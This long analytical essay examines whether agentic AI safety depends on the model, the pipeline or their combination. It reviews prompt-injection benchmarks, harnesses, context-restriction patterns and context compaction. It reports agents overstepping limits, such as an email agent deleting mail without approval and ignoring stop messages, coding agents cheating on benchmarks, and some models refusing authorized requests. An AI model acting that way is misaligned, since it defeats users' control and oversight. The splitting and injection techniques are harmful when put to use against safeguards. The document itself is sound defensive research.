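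Developers also train models on simulated attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes how OpenAI used self-play to train an attacking model called GPT-Red. OpenAI then trains its main models to withstand GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. GPT-Red can keep producing new attacks, so the main models do not simply memorize a fixed list. They may still overfit to GPT-Red's attacks, so tests by outsiders are more informative.

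### Measured resistance to prompt injection

In OpenAI's own tests, attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an eighteenfold reduction. The attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also used in training. The security firm Gray Swan runs an external benchmark that counts a case as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. The table gives OpenAI's results on that benchmark and the Claude results that The Decoder reported for it. It also includes VentureBeat's figures for an earlier Claude model in two settings.

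| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
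| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |

Each company's newer model did much better than its older one. The table does not rank the companies against each other, because they may have used different attacks and safeguards. Two later Claude models continued the trend. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark, and found that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test it reported. But it also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

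If attempts against Opus 4.6 were independent, a 17.8% chance of success each time would make at least one success in 200 almost certain. The measured rate was 78.6%, so all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of cases. Training can therefore produce some resistance that repeated attempts do not overcome, although an attacker who fails in one case can move to another.

### From the bare model to the pipeline

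The main objection to the model view is that a model may lose its resistance to attacks when it is used in a pipeline. In the table, for example, Opus 4.6 withstood every attack as a coding agent but gave way in most cases when it worked through a graphical interface. A firm that chose the model for its coding score would have learned little from that score about how well the model resists attacks in a graphical interface.

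Some tests also leave out much of what an agent does. *IH-Benchmark* notes that an earlier benchmark, IHEval, gave models a ready-made record of tool calls and results. In real use, an agent chooses its own calls, and each result affects what it does next. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* describes a further difficulty with long tasks, in which many turns may separate a rule from the text that conflicts with it.

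Multi-agent pipelines also make it harder for a model to rank its sources. A model can rank an instruction correctly only if the harness labels its source correctly, so *When Context Gets Root* treats correct labeling as a security requirement. If the invoice firm's harness presents the reader's record to the planner as a user message, the planner's model will tend to give an instruction planted in the record as much weight as a user's request. Training the model to rank sources better could then make this failure more likely, because the model would defer more strongly to the wrong label.

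Supporters of the model view reply that developers should train models in the settings where they will work. OpenAI has begun to do this by teaching Astra to use common sense in agent tasks and to take care with consequential actions. Results can improve quickly in settings where models do poorly. The figure for Opus 4.8 was 31.5% in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, but The Decoder later reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The newer result is for the model running in Anthropic's own software and may include safeguards, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

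A developer can train a model in its own products much more easily than in every customer's pipeline. Work on agents that deal with other agents is also at an early stage. In one of OpenAI's new tests, an agent on a browsing task finds a message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed them. OpenAI says it has not yet measured agents that work for the same user in the same harness, although it noticed such agents communicating in internal testing. The invoice firm's four agents are set up similarly and rely on one another's messages for every payment.

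## The case for testing only whole configurations

Supporters of a third view think developers can only measure the safety of a particular configuration of model and pipeline, because neither part has a general level of safety. They reject the assumption, shared by the arguments for the pipeline and for the model, that if one part is safe, it stays fairly safe when the other changes.

### Two models in two pipelines

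Suppose the invoice firm tests two models in two pipelines and counts how often each configuration makes a payment that it should not.

| | Pipeline P | Pipeline Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Model B | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both models fail 20% of the time on average, and so do both pipelines, but the safer model depends on the pipeline. If the firm already uses pipeline P, model B would make three times as many bad payments as model A, a difference of 20 percentage points. If it uses Q, the reverse is true. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that neither choice matters.

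Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the pipeline depends on which model is in it. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define it by writing the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ as a sum:

$$\bar{y}_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all configurations, $\alpha_m$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the harness's average minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the remainder. In the example, $\mu$ is 20%, every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is zero, and $\gamma$ is −10 points for A in P and for B in Q, and +10 points for the other two configurations.

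Researchers often report the size of an effect as eta-squared, a factor's share of all the variation in the results:

$$\eta^2_{\text{factor}} = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}.$$

$SS$ stands for "sum of squares". The total is the sum of the squared distances between each result and the overall average. A factor's sum of squares is calculated the same way, with the factor's effect on each result in place of the distance. Suppose the firm ran 100 cases in each configuration and scored a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. There were 80 failures in 400 cases, so the total is $80 \times 0.8^2 + 320 \times 0.2^2 = 64$. The interaction contributes $400 \times 0.1^2 = 4$, so its eta-squared is only $4/64$, or 6.25%, even though the wrong combination of model and pipeline triples the failure rate. The model and the pipeline each have an eta-squared of zero. The other 93.75% is variation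 between cases in the same configuration, since even a configuration that fails 10% of the time produces both ones and zeros.

### Rankings that reverse in real agents

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind. It tested four models in each of three agent harnesses on 128 cases. In each case the user asks for something harmless, but the agent encounters an instruction planted in a file, message or setting while it works. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved.

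| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses. Moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot cut the attack success rate by 42 points for GLM-5.2 and by only 4 points for MiniMax M3. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they present the source of a text and what the user has authorized. In one case, GLM-5.2 released credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues accept that single runs cannot establish the cause, and conclude that developers must evaluate each configuration.

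The same table counts against the strongest version of the third view. Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate in all three harnesses, so a firm could have ruled it out after testing the four models in any one of them. The method described above attributes 66.0% of the variation among the twelve rates to the models' averages, 18.5% to the harnesses' averages and 15.5% to the interaction. These shares are much larger than 6.25% because they exclude variation between individual runs. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary task success across five models and five harnesses. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in average scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

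So general answers do seem to exist, but they are rough. A firm could have learned from them to avoid Kimi K2.6, but not whether to choose GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M3.

### Safety Under Scaffolding

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested the question with more models and several kinds of safety. The study uses "scaffold" for the arrangement around the model, and ran six leading models from February 2026 in four conditions:

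- In a direct call, the model receives a question and answers it.
- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the text of the question.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

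Each condition used the same four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A set of prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether it refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look harmful. The last benchmark tests sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it. All except the XSTest and OR-Bench set were multiple choice.

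Gringras preregistered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The plan set a margin of 2 points either way for counting a scaffold as equivalent to a direct call. The paper lists later changes. For instance, Gringras added the sycophancy benchmark after realizing that the items first chosen for it tested factual knowledge. The study collected 62,808 results and excluded 2,696, mostly because a different version of Gemini had answered 2,000 of the sycophancy questions. That left 60,112 scored evaluations.

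Averaged over models and benchmarks, direct calls gave safe answers 75.9% of the time, ReAct 75.1% and the multi-agent scaffold 75.0%. Both scaffolds were within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce gave 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras had built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, but the loss was still 5.6 points with Opus excluded.

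The loss came partly because the model usually left out the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question. Gringras traced 150 questions through the map-reduce scaffold and found options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. The options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The final call received the whole question again, but most of the workers had answered without the options.

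Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 cases on each of five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most of the models, though exactly how much is uncertain because the repair also changed the wording of the prompts.

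Some of the 7.3 points may come from a change in the test rather than a less safe system. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same items with and without answer options. Without options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the others, so the difference in scoring may explain part of these gaps. The omission matters more to someone designing a pipeline, because one step failed to pass on something the next step needed, as in Zhou and colleagues' group-chat leak.

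The average also hides large differences between models. Map-reduce lowered the overall safety scores of Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 by 15.5 and 15.1 points, but raised those of Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro by almost a point. The contrast was sharpest on sycophancy. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct calls but only 32.2% of map-reduce runs, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models in that test moved by only 0.4 points. Map-reduce removed nearly all of Opus's advantage over Llama 4, though the two did not change places as models A and B did.

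One possible reason is that the sub-questions often repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, doing so for 50% of items with Opus and 26% with Llama. Models gave sycophantic answers 75% of the time when the sub-questions repeated these details and 60% when they did not. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis that needs testing in a new experiment.

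Two pipelines with the same diagram can behave differently. In another experiment, Gringras compared chains that all made four calls to the model and varied only the instructions for reviewing an answer. With minimal instructions, accuracy on BBQ changed by less than 4 points for every model. Instructions to look hard for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Models more often answered that a question "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. Instructions to look hard for misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by between 0.4 and 18.7 points. A configuration therefore has to include the exact prompts, because results from one pipeline with a reviewer may not apply to another whose reviewer has different instructions.

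### What a small share of variance means

Gringras also calculated how much of the variance in all 60,112 results each factor accounted for.

| Source of variation | Eta-squared |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Interaction of model and benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Interaction of scaffold and benchmark | 1.5% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remaining variation | 77.6% |

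(The shares add up to slightly less than 100% because some combinations have missing results.)

The pipeline can have large effects even though the scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. Most of the variance lies between individual yes-or-no results, so even a large effect can account for a small share. In the invoice example, a tripled failure rate accounted for 6.25%. The scaffold's share is also an average over three scaffolds, two of which did very little, and effects in opposite directions cancel out. Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points and raised them on the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts by 8.4.

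The choice of scaffold can have a very large effect on a single model's benchmark score. Compared with a direct call, DeepSeek scored 9.7 points higher on TruthfulQA with the multi-agent scaffold and 37.8 points lower with map-reduce, a difference of 47.5 points between the two scaffolds.

The benchmark's large share mainly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others. With direct calls, models gave safe answers 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. The benchmark's share is some 33 times larger than the scaffold's, but that doesn't mean scaffolds are unimportant, because a firm can't make its system safer by choosing an easier test.

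Shares of variance also depend on what the experimenter chose to compare. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, agents had to find facts in long patient histories. Changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness when the analysis included all five models, but less when it included only three of them.

This dependence is especially important for permission limits. Gringras's benchmarks score answers to questions. No agent could send money or delete a file, so an enforced limit would have had nothing to block. If the invoice firm moved its approval rule into the bank tool, its scores on all four benchmarks would stay the same. The 0.5% is therefore not evidence for or against enforced permissions.

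Enforced limits are also the clearest exception to the third view. Suppose the firm keeps pipeline P but gives it a bank tool that blocks all the payments that models A and B wrongly made. Their failure rates would fall from 10% and 30% to zero, and any other model's failure rate on those payments would also be zero. The firm could confirm this by testing the tool without running any model. It would still need to test the whole configuration to find out how many legitimate payments get made, because some models in Siu and colleagues' experiments declined requests that the user had authorized.

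The third view also implies that no single score can say how safe a model is. Gringras tested this by estimating a generalizability coefficient for a score averaged over all the benchmarks and scaffolds. In its usual form, this is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pI}}{n_I} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pJ}}{n_J} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pIJ}}{n_I n_J}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance from lasting differences between models. The other variances arise because models respond differently to different scaffolds ($I$), benchmarks ($J$) and particular combinations of the two. The numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks are $n_I$ and $n_J$. If $G$ is near 1, models that score well would probably also score well on other benchmarks and scaffolds. If it is near 0, a buyer can learn almost nothing from the score about how the models would compare elsewhere.

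The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide largely because the calculation used only five models. On this evidence, a single score could be nearly useless or quite reliable. Gringras argues that nobody should base a decision to deploy a model on such a score, which seems right. But the result does not show that models have no general level of safety. An earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave an estimate of 0.000 and concluded that model rankings reverse completely between benchmarks. The estimate rose after Gringras corrected the data.

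The unreliability came largely from models ranking differently on different benchmarks, which accounted for about 59% of the variance in the calculation. The study therefore gives more support to asking what kind of safety a model has than to claiming that everything depends on the pipeline. Gringras projects that $G$ would rise to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

### Goals that need both a model and a record

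Another argument for the third view is that some kinds of safety depend on the model and the pipeline together. *LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, makes this argument using the goal "do not facilitate weapons production". A user could gather the necessary information over many sessions that each look harmless. To prevent this, the model has to recognize which pieces of information are dangerous together, and the memory and tools around it have to control what the system stores and provides across sessions. The system can do harm even when each part works correctly, because a model that sees only the current session will miss the pattern and a database that holds every session cannot interpret it.

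The invoice firm could face a similar problem. Suppose the employee with the shell company sets up four more, and the five take turns billing the firm, one a month, each for a modest sum and vaguely described advice. A manager approves every invoice. In any one month, the payment agent's model is shown one ordinary approved payment. The firm's accounts record all five payments, but a rule that adds up payments to each supplier would find nothing unusual. A person or model has to read the five descriptions together and notice that none of them describes any work. This is harder for ordinary software to catch than the split €9,000 invoice.

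This produces an interaction with a different shape. Suppose the system misses 20% of such frauds when it has both a capable model and access to past invoices, and 90% otherwise. If the firm starts with neither, adding only one of them doesn't help, but adding both lowers the miss rate by 70 percentage points. An experiment that reported average effects would attribute a 35-point reduction to each change, although the firm would see no reduction from making just one.

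The paper proposes "hybrid alignment" as the remedy. Developers would train models to look for and use information recorded by the rest of the system, and design the rest of the system to provide the information models need to judge safety. Experts in the relevant field would have to specify this information.

Some configurations are still predictable even though both parts are needed, since a good record of past invoices should help any model that can use it. Keeping a record also creates new risks. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes attackers corrupting an agent's long-term memory, extracting private information from it, and using ordinary conversations to plant material that affects later sessions. It recommends that systems store as little as possible and let people review and delete what they store. In the HarnessRisk tests, the attacker's influence remained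 in stored memory, settings or other lasting data after 4.0% to 23.9% of runs, depending on the configuration. A firm that adds a record to catch slow frauds would need to control who can write to it.

### What a sound comparison needs

An experiment can measure the interaction between model and pipeline only if it runs every model in every pipeline on the same cases. Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only in OpenClaw, where the attack success rates were 75.6% and 47.7%, respectively. These figures don't show how either model would have done in Nanobot.

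Everything except the model and the pipeline should stay the same across tests. When Wang and colleagues changed the harness, they kept the same tasks, exact model version, serving software, context size and time limit. They let each harness use its own prompts and its own rules for retrying and stopping, because those are part of what a user gets. Such a comparison can show which harness works better but not which feature is responsible, so they also built a simple harness of their own and switched off one feature at a time. Bai and colleagues rebuilt the files, memory and simulated services before each run so that one attack could not affect the next.

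Small differences in method can pass for differences in safety. Gringras's earlier account describes a joint exercise in which government testing bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how each had extracted the answers and how much text each had let the model produce. Gringras nearly published a similar error. A scoring program read the pronoun "I" as the letter of an answer option, which produced a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw answers, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points.

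The number of cases matters more for an interaction than for a simple comparison. If each configuration has 100 independent cases and fails about 20% of the time, each failure rate has a standard error of 4 points. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of four rates and has a standard error of 8 points. The margin of error is about 16 points, which is small enough to detect the reversal in the invoice example, where moving from P to Q raises A's failure rate by 20 points and lowers B's by 20, an interaction of 40 points. With 30 cases per configuration, as in Hossain and colleagues' ChannelGuard tests, the margin would be about 29 points, and an experiment could miss an interaction large enough to change which model a firm should buy. Running the same cases in every configuration usually reduces the margin, and so does repeating each case several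 times.

A report of the comparison should give the result for each configuration, and not just the averages for models and pipelines. It should state:

- the exact model version and prompts, and the number of cases and repeated runs;
- the rule for counting a failure, and how often the scorer agreed with an independent check;
- benign utility, or another measure that separates safety from competence, such as Feng and colleagues' harmless twins;
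- what happened to answers that the scorer could not read.

These details can change a result. ReAct lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when the analysis left those answers out. In the HarnessRisk study, a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and its verdicts matched fixed rules in 89.7% of 360 runs. That agreement is high enough to support the 42-point change in GLM-5.2, but the 4-point change in MiniMax M3 is less certain.

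### Whether anyone can afford it

The obvious objection is that there are too many configurations to test. Wang and colleagues needed 8,025 runs to test 25 pairs of model and harness three times on each of 107 tasks. In a multi-agent pipeline, the number of configurations grows much faster because each agent can use a different model. With five models to choose from, the invoice firm could fill its four roles in $5^4 = 625$ ways. Bai and colleagues used 384 runs per configuration, and at that rate testing all 625 would take 240,000 runs for this one pipeline.

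The objection is right that nobody can test every configuration, but the invoice firm needs to test only those it might deploy. If it has one pipeline and two candidate models, and uses the same model in every role, testing at the scale of HarnessRisk takes 768 runs. Published results contain some general information, so the firm can use them to choose the candidates. They would have ruled out Kimi K2.6 before the firm ran any tests, leaving it to compare GLM-5.2 with MiniMax M3 in its own pipeline.

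Smaller checks can also find some of the problems before any large test. Gringras recommends logging what reaches each agent and checking that it includes the instructions that matter for safety, and judges that this takes few resources. Such a log would have shown that the answer options were missing after a few questions. At the invoice firm, it would show whether the payment agent's context ever contains the rule about approvals.

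However, if the firm tests only the final configuration and finds that it makes a bad payment in 10% of cases, it knows that the system is not good enough, but not whether to change the model or the pipeline. To find out, it has to swap one and keep the other, which means doing some of the extra testing that a crossed comparison requires. It also has to repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model or someone rewrites a prompt. A rule built into the bank tool needs less retesting, because a new model cannot change which payments the tool blocks.

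## Whether limiting what each agent sees makes a system safer

If the invoice firm keeps suppliers' emails away from its payment agent, a prompt injection planted in an email cannot reach that agent directly. But the payment agent also cannot notice that an invoice describes no actual work, which makes misuse harder to spot. Supporters of the pipeline view tend to stress the protection against injection, while supporters of the model view stress that a model cannot use its judgment on facts it never receives.

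### Six patterns that restrict context

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns that all stop untrusted text from determining an agent's actions, mostly by controlling which text a model sees and when.

- In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one or more actions from a fixed list. It never sees what the actions return, so the results cannot influence it.
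- In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text. That text can still change the details of an action, such as the body of an email, but it cannot add an action to the list.
- In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. (The map-reduce scaffold that lost the answer options in Gringras's study split up a question instead of a set of documents.)
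- In the dual-model pattern, one model reads untrusted text and has no tools, while another has the tools and never sees that text.
- In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete program that calls tools and uses tool-less models to process untrusted text. A system called CaMeL works this way.
- In the context-minimization pattern, software removes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it. A customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount can then affect which offers it looks up, but not how it writes the reply.

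### The dual-model pattern in the invoice system

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023, in which a privileged model has the tools and a quarantined model reads untrusted text.

1. An employee asks the system to pay the invoice for a particular order. The privileged model sees this request but not the supplier's email. It plans to have the email read, look up the manager's approval and make one payment.
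2. The quarantined model reads the email and writes down the amount and the account number.
3. Ordinary software stores these values under the names AMOUNT and ACCOUNT. It gives the privileged model the names but not the values.
4. The privileged model asks the bank tool to pay AMOUNT to ACCOUNT.
5. The software fills in the real values and sends the request to the bank.

If the email contains planted instructions to pay ten other invoices, the quarantined model might follow them. But it has no bank tool, and nothing it writes enters the privileged model's context, so the system still makes one payment.

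However, the planted text could make the quarantined model return an attacker's account number, and the software would then send the €4,200 there. A format check would not catch this, because the attacker's account number is real, so the firm would still need to check the number against its list of supplier accounts.

In their case study of an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that an injection can still manipulate the quarantined model, which could then hide confidential data in a draft reply that the privileged model sends without seeing. Their other case studies have similar gaps. A file assistant might commit in advance to using only the commands that find and move files, but an injection could still make it copy a sensitive file to a public drive. When a recruitment system reads each résumé separately, candidates cannot lower each other's rankings, but they can still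 trick the model into overstating their own experience.

The patterns also make agents less useful. A database agent that never sees the results of its queries cannot judge whether they answer the question. The safest coding agent in the case studies sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. The case studies are designs rather than experiments, so they do not measure how much usefulness is lost. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns because they think no single one is likely to be enough.

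The dual-model pattern does nothing to stop misuse and may make it harder to notice. The privileged model would handle a shell company's invoice as the placeholders AMOUNT and ACCOUNT. Only the quarantined model would see the invoice's description, "consultancy, second quarter", and it would not know who had asked for the payment or have any way to object.

### Harm that no agent can see

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies failures that arise because the relevant facts are in different places. In its main example, a company's research department has a secret project called Titan. The department's agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. A marketing agent, instructed to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an email telling them about the improvement. It does not know that the name is secret, because only the research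 department knows this.

Wu and Gong call this a context-fragmented violation. Let $G_i$ be what agent $i$ knows, and let $G$ be what all the agents know together. A sequence of actions $S = \langle a_1, \dots, a_m \rangle$ is a context-fragmented violation if

$$\text{Verify}(a_k, G_i) = \text{allow for every } a_k, \quad \text{but} \quad \text{Verify}(S, G) = \text{block},$$

where $i$ is the agent that takes action $a_k$. No check that uses only $G_i$ can reliably catch such a violation, just as the bank tool could not tell the two €4,200 consultancy payments apart.

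Wu and Gong ran eight models on 200 workflows in a simulated company, 160 of which would break a company policy. The company had 17 agents in seven departments, and each agent's instructions described only the policies it would realistically know. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead with 13.8% of the violating workflows, GPT-4.1 with 40.6% and GPT-5.4-mini with 97.5%.

These rates are weaker evidence against restriction than they seem. The experiment did not test the same agents with knowledge of every department's policies, so it cannot show how many violations came from the missing context. By definition, an agent cannot recognize a context-fragmented violation from what it knows, yet Opus declined 86.2% of the violating workflows. Many of them may have contained a visible warning sign, such as staff records going to a personal cloud account. Opus may also have been cautious in general, in which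 case it would have declined some harmless work too. The figures are also inconsistent, since the paper's breakdown by type of violation implies a rate of about 4% for Opus.

Wu and Gong's remedy adds software beside each agent without giving the agents more to read. The software labels each agent's messages with the source of their information. Before the marketing agent's email goes out, its software queries the research department's software about whether Titan may be mentioned outside the company, and receives only a yes or no. With this check, between 3.1% and 6.2% of the violating workflows went through, depending on the model.

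Across the benchmark, the check caught 96% of violations, and 93% of the workflows it blocked were violations. Those figures imply that it also blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows, which many businesses would find unacceptable. The check works only if someone has recorded that Titan is secret. Still, the result suggests that agents don't need to know one another's secrets if another part of the system holds the facts needed to protect those secrets.

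### Splitting a harmful request on purpose

If each agent sees only part of the context, a user could misuse the system by splitting a harmful request into pieces. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues) describes a wider weakness of this kind, in which a model's safety training fails to carry over between inputs that have the same meaning but different forms.

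*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, extends the idea to agents. The experiment split harmful requests across several files, and in some conditions sub-agents read the files for the main agent. It tested five models in 11 conditions, which combined five ways of splitting a request with two arrangements of agents.

The results depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 reached a mean score of 0.591 in one multi-agent condition. Higher scores indicate less safe behavior, but this score does not necessarily mean that the system carried out 59% of the requests. Gemma 4 31B became less safe when a single agent read the pieces, but scored near zero in every multi-agent condition. Qwen3.6-Plus remained robust throughout.

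Gemma was no less safe with sub-agents than alone, which would not be expected if dividing a request among agents always hid the harm. Its agents may have refused, or they may have failed to combine their results. Only a refusal would be reassuring, because a more capable model might manage to combine them. The effect of splitting up the context differed so much between models that these results give some support to testing whole configurations.

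The experiment also suggests that a designer might look for this kind of misuse at the agent that combines the pieces. If a harmful result needs all of them, that agent has the best chance of recognizing the harm, provided it receives enough of the original text and not just short reports from the sub-agents.

### Instructions that disappear in a summary

Agents can also lose information that nobody meant to withhold. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the harness typically asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

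Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described a possible example in February 2026. She had asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails, and she ran to the computer to stop it. In a post that Willison quoted, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which made the agent lose her original instruction.

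That explanation is Yue's inference. When someone suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed something (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). Losing the original instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

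In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions, giving a similar instruction to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

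When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was therefore an important cause, but probably not the only one. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. An agent whose limit conflicts with its apparent goal may follow the goal.

Conversation length could be another cause. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites research in which models obeyed prohibitions less as a conversation grew longer, even without compaction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) helps separate the two explanations by comparing three versions of the same context. Agents never exceeded their limits with the full text or with a summary that kept the limits, but they did so 87% of the time with a summary that left them out. The test used four kinds of task that had produced many failures,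 so 87% is not a typical rate. The comparison still shows that a shorter context can be as safe as a full one if it keeps the limits.

### Which instructions get lost

Stronger models can also lose rules when they summarize their context. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating and counted how many were missing from each summary. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules on average, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, although the harness's prompt called for summaries to include lasting constraints. Across the models, about 0.9 rules were missing from the first summary and 1.9 by the tenth. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a missing rule stays missing unless someone restates it.

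Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 instructions from users. The next summary kept 81% of the instructions overall, but summaries dropped 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. They suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it must not do. An agent can also often recover a lost feature request by looking at its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The 81% average is therefore misleading for safety, because limits on an agent's authority are mostly instructions about what to leave alone, which summaries drop more often.

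An agent can start breaking a rule before it loses that rule from its context. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary, so the cheating could have caused some of the losses.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses in a larger set of tests, where the summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. The researchers mostly used smaller open models and stated each constraint once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). These conditions are harder than those in many real sessions, where users may repeat themselves.

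Their remedy was to have a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which the harness added to each summary. The list retained more than 90% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The listed constraints are still only instructions, which a model can fail to follow.

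The review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting text does more damage than shortening it. A harness can shorten a context by replacing old tool results with a placeholder and leaving the instructions unchanged. In one study of coding tasks, agents whose harness did this solved as many problems as agents that relied on summaries, at lower cost.

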